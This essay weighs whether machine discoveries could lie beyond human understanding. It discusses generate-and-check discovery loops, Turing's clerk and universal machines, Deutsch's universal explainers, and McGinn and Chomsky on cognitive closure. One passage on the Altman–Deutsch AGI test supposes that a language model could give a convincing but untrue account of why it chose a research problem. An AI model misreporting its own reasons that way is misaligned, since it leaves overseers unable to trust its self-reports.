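These mechanisms often work together in a loop. A model generates candidates, a checker rejects the bad ones, and the model learns from the rest and tries again. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse this loop mathematically. They prove that it will eventually find every correct result in a finite domain if it starts without errors and meets four conditions:

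1. It keeps the correct results it has found.
2. Each undiscovered result keeps enough of a chance of turning up that, if it stayed undiscovered, its chances over all rounds would add up to infinity. Chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would be enough, but chances that halve every round would not.
3. The checker accepts any correct candidate with at least some fixed probability.
4. The checker never accepts a wrong candidate.

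The theorem sets no time limit, so it is about what a machine can find in principle. In practice, discovery slows down because the model keeps finding the same things. Suppose the j-th most likely result appears with probability proportional to 1/j^α, where α is greater than 1. After S useful attempts, the expected number of times it has appeared is about S/j^α. The model will typically have found the results for which this number is at least one, which are those up to rank about S^(1/α). So D distinct discoveries take about D^α attempts. If α is 2, making ten times as many discoveries requires a hundred times as many attempts. Avestimehr and colleagues stress that this law is not universal, because it depends on the assumed pattern of probabilities.

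The loop can also stall completely, for instance if retraining keeps favouring results like those the model has already found. The chance of finding something different may then shrink every round. Suppose an undiscovered result starts with a chance of 1 in 1,000 per round and the chance halves each time. Over infinitely many rounds, its chances add up to only 1 in 500, so the model will almost certainly never find it. Pulling the model partway back towards a fixed starting distribution after each round prevents this.

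Imperfect checking causes another kind of failure, which Avestimehr and colleagues call the contamination trap. If a checker mistakenly accepts one wrong candidate in a thousand, a batch of a million candidates, 900,000 of them wrong, will leave 900 errors. Early on, when the batch also contains 10,000 new correct results, about 8% of the new material is wrong. Later, when easy discoveries have run out and a batch contains only 100 new correct results, the same checker leaves new material that is 90% wrong, and the model learns mostly from mistakes. A proof assistant avoids the trap because it doesn't accept invalid proofs, a protection that laboratory science lacks. This is probably one reason why AI's most striking discoveries of 2026 were in mathematics.

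A model also cannot find a result it never generates. A result that has zero probability in the model's starting distribution stays out of reach unless retraining widens the range of possible outputs. Language models give almost any string of words some probability, so in practice they are limited to what they are likely to produce with the computing power available. The recombination objection is therefore still partly right, because ideas far from anything in the training data may be too improbable to find. Human experts can help by suggesting a direction that the model would rarely try.

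### Who asks the question?

The *NOVA* analysis treats discoveries as separate items in a fixed space of possibilities. Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out conceptual reframing, where scientists change what they are looking for. Many sceptics now focus their doubts on reframing, saying that machines can answer questions but don't pose them.

Zahavy, of Google DeepMind, gives a version of this argument in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He grants that language models are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at deduction, but he thinks they lack abduction, the forming of new explanatory hypotheses. His main example is general relativity, which Einstein reached when there was little observational data to find patterns in. Einstein wrote in a 1952 letter, discussed in *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), that no logical path leads from experience to the basic principles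 of a theory, and that scientists get there by an intuitive jump.

Part of this claim can be tested. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) gave models problems in which the stated constraints ruled out the usual answer. On the main version of the test, three models answered correctly in 159 of 162 attempts, so they could abandon the usual answer when it did not fit. But the researchers had supplied the constraints. Einstein had to work out for himself which assumptions to question, and the experiment does not show whether a model can do that.

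Google's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, is more direct evidence against the limit Zahavy proposes. *The Socratic PAUSE* notes that laboratory work has confirmed selected predictions from the system's hypotheses, and describes the limit as still under debate. Forming a hypothesis that survives an experiment looks much like abduction, though on a much smaller scale than relativity. Scientists also still gave the system its research goals.

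In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) recalls a colleague who argued that AI cannot be creative because no AI has posed a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replies that an open problem takes years to gain that kind of prestige, and that the best models have been capable of independent research-level mathematics for less than a year. This explains well why machines haven't yet posed a famous question, but it doesn't show that they will.

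A program can easily produce endless conjectures, but picking the ones worth answering is hard, and no proof assistant can check whether a question is interesting. A program that learns by trial and error therefore gets much less feedback when choosing questions than when proving theorems. A better test of a machine's questions than fame would be whether mathematicians choose to work on them and whether the answers turn out to be useful elsewhere.

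A machine that only answered people's questions could still go beyond human limits in the first four senses, because its answers could be new, enormous or baffling. But people would understand what each discovery was about, since they had asked the question. A machine that chose its own questions and framed them in its own concepts would be more likely to produce something people could never understand.

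## Why might every machine discovery be within human reach in principle?

The theory of computation gives the main reason to think every machine discovery might be within human reach in principle, even if a machine framed its own questions in its own concepts. However strange a machine's ideas are, it reaches them through a long series of very simple operations, and a person can do each of those operations too.

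The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine can write down any discovery it makes as a finite text.
2. It can break that text into elementary steps.
3. A person with pencil and paper can carry out each step.
4. So a person can follow any discovery a machine makes.

Computers store everything as strings of symbols, so a computer that has run for a finite time can always print out what it has found. If it has found a theorem, the text is a proof. If it has learned a skill, such as playing Go, the text may just be the program, including the millions of numbers in its neural network. That text would be very hard to learn from, but the first premise only requires it to be finite.

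The second premise is easiest to see in mathematics, because a proof assistant accepts a proof only if every step follows a fixed rule. In other computations, the elementary steps are the processor's instructions. A discovery in chemistry also depends on measurements, which reasoning cannot replace, but people can repeat them.

### Turing's clerk

The third premise goes back to the 1930s, when a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Thousands of them worked by rote in business, government and research, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to prove that no set procedure could decide, for every formula in a standard system of logic, whether it has a proof. To prove this about every possible procedure, he first had to establish what a person following one can do.

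Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, imagines a clerk who writes symbols on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. The page doesn't need to be two-dimensional, so Turing replaces it with a single strip of squares, the tape. The clerk uses a finite number of different symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. The clerk can also take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance. For example, nobody can see at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, so the clerk has to compare them figure by figure.

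Turing also gives the clerk a finite number of "states of mind". He argues that this limit barely restricts what the clerk can compute, since the clerk can avoid a complicated state of mind by writing more on the tape. In one step, the clerk changes a single symbol or looks at a nearby square, and perhaps enters a new state of mind. The current state of mind and the symbols in view completely determine the next step.

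A short table of rules can therefore describe everything the clerk does. These rules, for example, add one to a number, starting from its last digit:

- If the digit is 9, replace it with 0 and move one square to the left.
- If the digit is anything from 0 to 8, replace it with the next digit up and stop.
- If the square is blank, write 1 and stop.

Given 1,099, a clerk changes the last 9 to 0, then the other 9 to 0, then the 0 before it to 1, and stops at 1,100. The clerk could do this without ever having heard of addition.

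The clerk doesn't even have to remember the job. Turing points out that the clerk could stop after every step and leave a note explaining how to take one more step and write the next note. A different stranger could follow each note.

Turing used this analysis to argue that a machine can do anything the clerk can do. The central argument depends on the converse, that the clerk can do anything the machine can do, which is easier to show. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a program is already a list of exact instructions, and people can follow such a list without insight or ingenuity. In 1948 Turing wrote that "a man provided with paper, pencil, and rubber" amounts to a universal machine if he is disciplined enough.

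### Universal machines

Each machine in Turing's analysis of the clerk does one job, but he also designed a single machine that can do the job of any other. To do this, he turned a machine's table of rules into a string of letters, which could also be written as a number. A machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever needs only four rules, which in his code become the 47-digit number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. The universal machine starts with another machine's description on its tape. It finds the rule that applies, carries it out, and repeats.

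A device is computationally universal if it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Phones and supercomputers are both universal, apart from their finite memories. A supercomputer may finish in a second what would take a phone days, but with enough time and storage the phone could run any program the supercomputer can.

Turing's clerk has this property too, so people could in principle work through any program that an AI system runs, however intelligent it is. This includes neural networks, which mostly multiply and add numbers. Nobody lives long enough to do this for a large model, but "in principle" allows unlimited time.

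The third premise depends on what kind of machine makes the discovery. Turing's thesis was only about human calculation. In 1985 Deutsch proposed a physical principle, that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a completely different claim from Turing's and considers a closely related version of it an open question. If a future machine used a physical process that no Turing machine can imitate, the clerk could not retrace its work. Today's AI systems run on ordinary digital chips, so the premise holds for them. It would also hold for quantum computers, which are much faster at some tasks but can't compute anything that a Turing machine couldn't eventually compute.

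### What do people have that chimpanzees lack?

Some devices can do less than a Turing machine, however fast they are. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no tape to write on. Suppose one with ten states reads a row of As followed by a row of Bs, and must report whether the two rows are equally long. There are eleven possible rows of zero to ten As but only ten states, so at least two of these rows must leave the automaton in the same state. If those are the rows of three and seven As, and three Bs follow, the automaton gives the same answer in both cases, and one of those answers is wrong. An automaton with more states would still fail on long enough rows.

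A Turing machine can compare rows of any length by crossing off one A and one B at a time. One that works a million times faster gets the answer sooner, but it can't answer any question that the slower one couldn't eventually answer.

Many people who believe in human universality think that minds divide in the same way. Chimpanzees, like finite automata, lack an ability that more time would not give them, so they would never build an aeroplane or launch a rocket, even if the species lasted for ever without evolving. On this view, people have that ability, and a superintelligence would be like the faster Turing machine. It could hold more in mind and follow many lines of thought at once, so it might solve in a year a problem that would take human scientists centuries, but people would eventually solve it too. The superintelligence would therefore go beyond human limits in the third sense but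 not the fifth.

Supporters of this view challenge their opponents to name something useful that a superintelligence could do and human civilisation never could. Nobody has given a convincing example, but a chimpanzee couldn't name rockets as something that humans can build and chimpanzees can't. Supporters reply that human languages can describe anything, so people should at least be able to state the problems they can't solve. The language of the Pirahã, an Amazonian people, reportedly has no words for exact numbers, so nobody could currently state Fermat's Last Theorem in it. Its speakers could presumably add the words, which supports the reply. However, someone would first need the concept of an exact number, and the two sides disagree about whether people can form every concept they might need.

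It may also seem suspicious that the threshold for universality would lie just below the human level. Supporters can reasonably reply that the first species to cross it would be the one to start building science, probably soon afterwards, so we should expect to be only just above it. But the same is true of any threshold that a species must cross to start a civilisation, so there could still be others higher up.

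A more serious problem is that computational universality can't be what separates people from chimpanzees. Without paper, a human brain and a chimpanzee brain are both finite automata. With unlimited paper, a few simple rules are enough for universality. In 1962 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described a universal machine with seven states and four symbols, which needs at most 28 rules. A trainer might conceivably teach a chimpanzee to follow these rules using coloured tokens. Given unlimited tokens and rewards, the chimpanzee could then carry out every calculation in quantum theory without understanding any of them. If people have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees haven't, it must be a different kind of universality.

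### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can create and understand any explanation that any being could understand. He thinks this ability arrived in a single jump, and he illustrates such jumps with writing systems. A script with one sign for each word can express only the words that have signs, but a script with signs for the sounds of a language can express every word in it, including words that nobody has invented yet. He tentatively assumes that any machine that could really think would be a universal explainer too. He grants that such a machine might conceivably be at a lower level, but he knows of no plausible argument that separate levels exist.

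Deutsch argues against limits on human understanding in reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* quotes Rees's suggestion that some aspects of reality may be beyond the capacity of human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if "capacity" means speed and memory, computers can supply what is missing, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If it means some quality of mind that no amount of speed or memory could provide, he thinks Rees is in effect saying that the world is inexplicable. Deutsch compares a realm that only superhumans could understand to the realm of the gods, and says that anyone willing to believe in it had no reason to give up the Greek myth of Persephone as an explanation of the seasons.

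The part about speed and memory is fairly convincing. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins doubts that AI can make genuine scientific discoveries on its own. But he grants that in a closed space, such as a game with fixed rules, computers can make discoveries that people cannot. He lists their advantages as endurance, speed and calculating power. A person with unlimited time would be able to make up for all three.

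Deutsch goes further in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says that if another species had a special part of the brain for some kind of insight, that part could only be more computing hardware, exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could work out and send the same signals, so people could add one to their own brains. This may be true, but it goes beyond what "in principle" allows, because it changes the human brain. A machine's theory that people could understand only with an implant would be beyond human capacity.

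Deutsch's comparison with the gods is much less convincing. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees, yet it isn't supernatural. Some other theory could be beyond people in the same way, and the world would still be explicable, though not by people. The Scientific American reviewer thinks Rees's view is more scientific, since natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. Deutsch can answer that people understand a good deal about black holes anyway. Our evolution is a reason to expect limits to what we can understand, but we can't infer from it where those limits are.

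The reviewer also thinks physics is already running into cognitive limits. The reviewer says most physicists accept quantum mechanics because its predictions work, and few share Deutsch's view that it makes perfect sense once we accept that there are many parallel universes. This is weak evidence of a limit, because physicists who don't believe the many-worlds account generally understand it.

Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could prove him wrong, because his claim is philosophical. He argues instead that anyone who proposes a limit must explain why it exists. Otherwise, he says, people could declare anything impossible. Mathematicians can explain why some problems are undecidable, because they have proofs. Even then, if a law of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write the law down and study the function's properties.

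We can reasonably demand an explanation from someone who says that people will never understand consciousness, for example, but less so from Rees, who says only that there may be limits. Deutsch also needs to explain what makes human minds universal, and he concedes in his book that we have little explanation of the abilities involved.

Some critics say that Deutsch's claim has no more support than the claim that people can jump any height. Athletes have broken the high-jump record many times, and nobody knows exactly where the improvement will stop, but there is obviously a limit. Deutsch could reply that we know why jumping has a limit, because muscles can deliver only a limited amount of energy, whereas nobody has a similar explanation of why understanding would have one. But the critics are right that a long run of successes is compatible with a limit. The successes would be stronger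 evidence against a limit on understanding if we had some idea how soon people would reach one.

### Following every step without understanding

The original argument also has a gap. Its third premise is that people can carry out each step, and its conclusion is that they can follow the discovery. If "follow" only means carrying out the steps, the conclusion is true but not very interesting. If it means understanding the discovery, the premises don't support the conclusion.

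Turing himself distinguished following rules from understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1945 description of the problems his planned computer could solve, which were among those that human clerks could solve by "working to fixed rules, and without understanding". The third premise is so secure because it requires the clerk only to follow rules.

Suppose someone asks for the last digit of 7 to the power of 1,000,000. A clerk could keep multiplying by 7 and arrive at a number with 845,099 digits, the last of which is 1. Someone else might notice that the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, so the answer has to be 1 because a million is a multiple of four. This person knows why the answer is right and can say at once that 7 to the power of 2,000,003 ends in 3, while the clerk would have to do another million multiplications.

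The philosopher John Searle made a related point in 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese Room. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English, and people outside pass in questions written in Chinese. By following the rules, the person produces answers that convince the people outside they are dealing with a fluent speaker. Searle wanted to show that running a program isn't enough for a computer to understand. Many philosophers reply that the whole system of person, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Both sides agree that the person has not learned Chinese, so the question about the limits of human minds doesn't depend on who is right about the system.

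If the rulebook were an AI system's program and the answers set out a new theory of physics, the person could produce the theory by hand without understanding any of it. If the answers were in English, the person could try to learn the theory by reading them, but success would depend on how good the explanation was and what the person was able to learn, not on computational universality.

So the argument also needs the premise that every discovery has an explanation people can understand. Sometimes one idea makes a huge number of steps unnecessary, like the cycle in the powers of 7. No theorem guarantees that every discovery has such an idea behind it, or that the idea would be simple enough for a human mind. If people are universal explainers, as Deutsch believes, they can understand any explanation there is, and the argument would then only need every discovery to have an explanation.

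### From universal computation to universal explanation

Deutsch doesn't think computational universality is enough by itself. He told Patel that the case has two halves, hardware and software. A universal computer can run any program, but somebody has to provide it. A desktop computer from 1995 was as universal as today's, but it couldn't hold a conversation because nobody had written the software.

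People get most of their mental software by learning, and nobody can wipe a brain and load a different mind onto it. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's program on paper would be imitating the superintelligence without gaining its insights. Similarly, an emulator lets a laptop run games written for an old console by imitating the console step by step, but this doesn't improve the laptop's own word processor. The important question is therefore which programs a human mind can learn.

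Genes may limit the theories people can form, much as linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky think inborn structures shape every language people naturally learn. Deutsch replies that genetic software can still be changed, because genes determine only what is there at the beginning. That seems right for many inborn tendencies. But universality requires people to be able to overcome every inborn restriction that matters, and overcoming some of them doesn't show that people can overcome the rest.

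Deutsch guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human mind. An ape has much less memory than a person, but he doubts that this would matter, since people use only part of theirs at any moment. If he is right, apes have adequate hardware and still can't learn quantum theory from a teacher. People could likewise have adequate hardware to understand what a more intelligent being understands, but be unable to get the necessary software by learning. To rule this out, Deutsch has to maintain that human software can improve itself without limit and that an ape's can't.

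Patel questioned whether humans and animals differ so sharply. A cat that has never seen another animal open a door may climb onto a counter and jump onto the handle. It seems to have guessed how the door works and then tested the guess, which looks like a limited form of creativity. If creativity comes in degrees, human creativity may be limited too. Deutsch replied that the cat is running a very sophisticated genetic program, which would make the next cat do the same thing in the same circumstances. He said that telling a story around a campfire takes much less programming, yet no animal can do it. Both accounts fit the cat's behaviour, so the example doesn't settle whether the difference is a sharp one.

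### Why do people differ so much in what they learn?

Differences between people are another challenge to Deutsch's view. Patel cited a survey in which 21% to 24% of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy, which meant they couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing and, if they couldn't, in what sense humans would still be universal explainers.

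Deutsch answered that hardware can explain a failure only when someone has a brain defect or is using all of their memory or speed. He thinks a problem affecting nearly a quarter of the population must be one of software. He gave the example of Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain capable of learning it, but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate to a very alien place, where they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. In his view, people who can't read a driving licence belong to a different intellectual culture, and they would have to learn much of the culture that quantum computing belongs to before they could learn the subject.

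Patel then cited identical twins who grew up in different families. He said their IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly what we would get by testing the same person on two different days. This is easy to explain if genes determine much of the relevant hardware. Deutsch replied that the studies can't control for everything. For instance, parents might unknowingly respond to something in a child's appearance, and how they treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half might affect IQ. Identical twins would then get similar treatment in different homes because they look alike.

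This is possible, but it isn't a good explanation by Deutsch's own standards, because he doesn't identify the feature or the treatment. More likely, genes affect how easily people learn. But the twin studies measure how people differ under the conditions they grew up in, with ordinary schools and a few years of teaching, so they don't show that anyone has reached a limit of capacity. Someone who learns ten times more slowly than a physicist might still learn quantum theory in ten lifetimes. Nobody has given a struggling reader unlimited time and excellent teachers, so we don't know what would happen.

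The central argument can also hold if Deutsch is wrong about some people, because a discovery is within humanity's reach if even one physicist can understand it. But if the best physicists understand more than other people because of how their brains are built, a machine with a better design might understand things that even they could not learn. If they understand more only because they have learned more, a machine could probably teach them the rest.

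### Deutsch on today's AI

Deutsch sharply distinguishes current AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can think in all the ways that people can. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* lists the main points of one of Deutsch's talks, including that AGIs are people and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. On this view, ordinary AI doesn't create explanations, and an AGI would be a universal explainer with the same reach as any other person, so neither could have an explanation that people were unable to understand.

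Deutsch applied this distinction when Patel asked about a neural network that learns from financial history and finds profitable trades. He said the valuable part would be the programmer's idea of how to search for them. He thought a program might find opportunities other traders had missed, but that nothing less than an AGI could have had the idea of the smartphone.

In September 2025, David Deutsch accepted a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that a language model might one day pass. Sam Altman, who had named Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* as his favourite book, was in Berlin to collect an award. The organisers connected Deutsch by video from Oxford, according to TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*. Altman asked whether a future model, GPT-8, would count as AGI if it worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile general relativity with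 quantum mechanics. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it* reports that the model in his example could also describe how it found the theory and why it chose that problem. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch replied, as quoted in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

One objection, raised in Windows Central, is that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. Deutsch cares less about how many subjects a mind has mastered than about where its goals come from. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your*, he says that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", and that we know from people's stories that they are general intelligences. That is why it matters that GPT-8 could say why it took up the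 problem.

This part of the test would be hard to apply, because language models are good at writing stories. A model could convincingly explain why it had chosen quantum gravity even if its developers had trained it to work on the problem. Physicists could check the theory, but to check the story they would need evidence of how the model really worked, such as records of ideas it had tried and abandoned.

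The University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme lists a discussion with Deutsch on 30 July 2026 about the limitations of the language-model approach to AI. But even if GPT-8 passed Altman's test, this would not count against human universality as long as physicists could learn the new theory from the model.

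## Could some truths be closed to the human mind?

Deutsch thinks people can understand anything that any being can understand. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks people, like other animals, have a kind of mind that can grasp some truths and not others. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor have defended similar views. According to *Old and New Mysterians* (Murphy, 2025), the philosopher Owen Flanagan named this position "new mysterianism". McGinn and Chomsky think these truths are ordinary facts about nature that human minds happen to be poorly suited to understand, so the name is a little misleading in suggesting something supernatural.

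### McGinn's definition

In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn defined a type of mind M as cognitively closed to a property P when "the concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a grasp of P", and to a theory T when those procedures cannot give it an understanding of T.

A "type of mind" is a kind of mind, such as the rat's or the human's. A student who never manages to learn calculus isn't cognitively closed to it in this sense, because other people with the same type of mind have learned it. "Concept-forming procedures" are the ways a mind gets new ideas, such as extending an idea it already has or guessing at a hidden cause. A property is a feature of the world, such as being an electron, and a theory explains things using such properties.

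The definition of cognitive closure doesn't mention speed or memory, so if the human mind is closed to some truth, that truth is beyond the limit of capacity, and unlimited time and teaching would not help. The obstacle also has to lie in the mind itself. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, give the example of whatever lies beyond the edge of the visible universe. No creature on Earth could observe it, whatever kind of mind it had, so our inability to observe it isn't cognitive closure.

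A mind can be closed to an answer and still see that there is a question. McGinn illustrates this with a mind built the way the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought human minds were built, so that every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. This mind could notice that gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls as it gets hotter, and it could wonder why. The explanation is that the gas's molecules hit the walls harder and more often, but the mind could never find it because it couldn't form the idea of a molecule. It would be permanently baffled by something that isn't mysterious in itself. McGinn thinks people are in the same position with consciousness.

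### How McGinn argues for closure

McGinn assumes that some property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience, since otherwise consciousness would be a miracle. He then argues that people have two ways of looking for this property and that neither can succeed.

One way to investigate how our experiences depend on the brain is introspection, which acquaints us with the experiences but doesn't reveal how they depend on it. The other is to study the brain with our senses. McGinn says the senses present things laid out in space, and that nothing laid out in space seems able to explain experience.

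Scientists can form concepts of things they can't perceive, but McGinn thinks they do it by extending what they can perceive. For example, they could form the concept of a molecule by imagining ordinary objects on a much smaller scale. If they extend what they observe in the brain in the same way, they will only get concepts of other physical processes. They also need only physical properties to explain physical observations, so nothing would lead them to the property that explains consciousness.

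McGinn tries to list every way people form concepts, claims that none leads to the property, and concludes that people are closed to it. The reasoning is valid, but the list may be incomplete. McGinn says that mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on perception or introspection, and physicists have used mathematics to form concepts that aren't small-scale versions of anything visible. He would have to show that nothing similar could work for consciousness. At the crucial point, he invites readers to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. That is weak evidence, because people usually can't imagine the answer to a problem before someone has solved it.

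### Problems and mysteries

Chomsky gives a more general reason to expect that some truths are closed to us. He distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. Failing to solve a question does not show which kind it is. But he thinks we should expect some mysteries, because the structure that lets a mind do some things well prevents it from doing others. In his words, "our capacities of understanding and explanation have fixed scope and limits".

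Chomsky bases his argument on language. Children learn to speak from a fairly small and messy sample of sentences. He thinks they can do this because the human language faculty allows only certain kinds of grammar, so languages with other kinds can't be learned through it. A mind without such restrictions would have too many possible grammars to choose from and would never settle on one. He thinks science also depends on such inborn abilities, and that the ones that make people good at forming some theories may make them bad at forming others.

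This argument has two difficulties. First, a limit on one ability need not be a limit on the whole mind. Adults can often treat an invented language that breaks the usual patterns as a puzzle and work out its rules. Second, knowing that a mind has a definite structure doesn't tell us how much it can understand. In chess, the bishop and the knight both move by strict rules, but a bishop can never reach half of the squares on the board, while a knight can reach all of them, given enough moves. Chomsky gives good reasons to think that human thought follows rules, but we would need to know much more about those rules to say whether some truths are closed to us or, as Deutsch believes, none are.

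### The argument from other animals

The best-known argument for closure is an analogy with other animals. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and people can grasp things that a monkey can't, such as what an electron is. Human minds also evolved, so McGinn thinks there are probably truths that we can't grasp. In a 2012 article that Man Without Qualities' *Colin McGinn* (2012) reproduces in part, he calls human intelligence "an incremental adaptation based on earlier forms of intelligence", and adds that nobody would think those earlier forms were anywhere near omniscient.

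Boudry and colleagues report that other philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from evolution. These philosophers argue that our ancestors had to understand the world to survive, so we should expect it to make sense to us. But our ancestors only had to understand the parts of the world that affected them, so this argument gives us reason to expect people to be good at tracking animals, but no reason to expect them to be good at quantum physics.

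The philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett rejected the analogy. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (Dennett, 1991), a review of McGinn's first book on consciousness, he wrote that the monkey can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers: "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit." People are baffled by consciousness, so they at least understand the question. He thought language made the difference. If people can in principle understand every sentence of their language, he asked, why couldn't they understand the sentences that best explain consciousness?

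Dennett later restated this using the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. One of its books must be the best explanation of consciousness in under five hundred pages of short English sentences. This is true, but the best explanation may not be good enough for us to understand consciousness. The library must also contain the best book for teaching quantum theory to five-year-olds, and they still wouldn't understand the theory after hearing it. People can also follow the grammar of every sentence in a textbook without understanding the subject.

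In 2003, the philosopher Uriah Kriegel made the stronger claim that part of understanding a question is being able to understand its possible answers. This is plausible for yes-or-no questions, since anyone who understands "Is there a largest prime number?" knows what each answer would mean. It is less plausible for questions that ask why. Someone in ancient Athens could ask why the sun shines without any concept of nuclear fusion, and could think of the answer only as "whatever makes the sun shine". A good teacher could presumably have taught Athenians about fusion, so they weren't closed to it, but understanding the question didn't give them the concepts in the answer.

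Dennett challenged McGinn to name a real creature that can definitely understand some question but definitely can't understand the answer. Young children don't qualify, because they may understand the answer when they grow up. Some adults with learning disabilities may be an example, since they can ask why the sky is blue but would probably never follow the physics, however well it was taught. If so, someone can understand a question without being able to understand its answer. But this wouldn't show whether there are questions whose answers no human could understand.

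Erhan Demircioglu (2016) defends the analogy in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*. He distinguishes closure that comes from lacking language from closure that has nothing to do with language. Dennett's reply works only for the first kind. Dogs, for instance, can't see the difference between red and green the way most people can. A dog that learned to talk could ask what red looks like, but it still wouldn't know. So some limits on animal minds would remain even if animals could ask questions, and humans may have similar limits.

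Demircioglu even grants that people can ask questions about any property, because they only need a way to refer to it. Someone who knows no physics can ask, "What is the thing that physicists call space-time?" He also compares the analogy to an argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought there might be life on other planets because, like Earth, they have sunlight and moons. Such an argument can make a possibility worth taking seriously without making it probable.

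This defence seems right, and the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Kriegel, whom Demircioglu answers at more length in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, accepts that we can't assume an evolved mind is free of every kind of permanent ignorance. We also can't infer from the analogy how much we are missing. Language and teaching have let people understand far more than any other animal does, so the truths still closed to us could be many, or few and unimportant.

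### Having a theory that nobody can picture

Scientists sometimes accept a theory that makes no sense to them. In *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009), Chomsky describes how this happened with gravity. Galileo, Descartes and most of their successors thought of the world as a machine, in which one object could move another only by touching it. This fits an intuition about how objects behave that seems to be partly innate. Isaac Newton then explained the planets' orbits by a force that acted across empty space. He himself found this idea "inconceivable" and kept looking, without success, for a physical mechanism behind it.

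Over the following generations, Chomsky says, physicists gave up trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. He follows Hume in suggesting that gravity might be a permanent mystery to people. McGinn (2014), in *Mysterianism Revisited*, likewise distinguishes understanding a theory from understanding what it is about.

But students learn Newton's theory every year, explain it to each other and use it to solve new problems. There was also more to understand about why masses attract each other, and in 1915 Einstein partly explained it through curved space-time, with no force acting instantly at a distance. His explanation is no closer to common sense than Newton's, so people still lack a picture of gravity that feels natural. That is a much smaller loss than being unable to find or follow the truth.

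Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn confuses two kinds of closure. They call a mind representationally closed to something if it cannot, even in principle, produce the true theory of it, and psychologically closed if it cannot grasp the true theory intuitively. Someone could have a true theory without an intuitive grasp of it, just as mathematicians calculate with infinity while struggling to imagine an infinite space. People can also intuitively grasp a false theory, such as Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre.

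According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn concludes that the true theory of consciousness is out of reach, but his evidence is only that people find the subject bewildering. This criticism is partly fair, since McGinn does write that the "head spins in theoretical disarray" and relies heavily on what his readers can imagine. But his 1989 argument also concerns which concepts people can form, and without the right concepts nobody could even write down the theory.

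Vlerick and Boudry think people might have a correct theory of consciousness and still find it baffling. McGinn considered something like this psychological closure in 1989. He asked whether people would still be mystified if God revealed to them the property that explains consciousness, and answered that they probably wouldn't. He thinks the mystery comes from lacking the concept, so it would disappear if people could acquire it.

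If Vlerick and Boudry are right, their argument helps science more than it helps the central argument, which is about understanding. People can understand a tesseract without being able to picture it. But suppose a machine gave people a correct theory that they could use only to make predictions, because they could never see why it worked. They would have representational access to the theory, but it would still be beyond human understanding. Vlerick and Boudry say only that McGinn's argument doesn't establish closure. They don't claim to have ruled out a case like this.

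### Tools and the case of quantum mechanics

Dennett complained that McGinn had ignored what tools like pencil and paper make possible. Nobody could do much long division without them. Boudry and colleagues generalize this objection. They say mysterians describe the limits of a single bare brain, while science depends on brains aided by writing, instruments, mathematics and other people. People can also combine these aids in new ways, and nobody can list in advance what they will invent.

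They also think any limit on human understanding is more likely to be soft (their swamp) than hard (their wall), and only a hard limit would be a limit of capacity.

Their main example is quantum mechanics, which has a good claim to be the most baffling theory people have. Part of the reason is that it doesn't treat probabilities in the usual way. Each path a particle could take to a detector has a number called an amplitude, which can be negative. To find the probability that the particle arrives, physicists add the amplitudes and square the result. Suppose there are two paths, each with an amplitude of 1/2:

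- With one path blocked, the probability is (1/2)² = 1/4.
- With both paths open, it is (1/2 + 1/2)² = 1.
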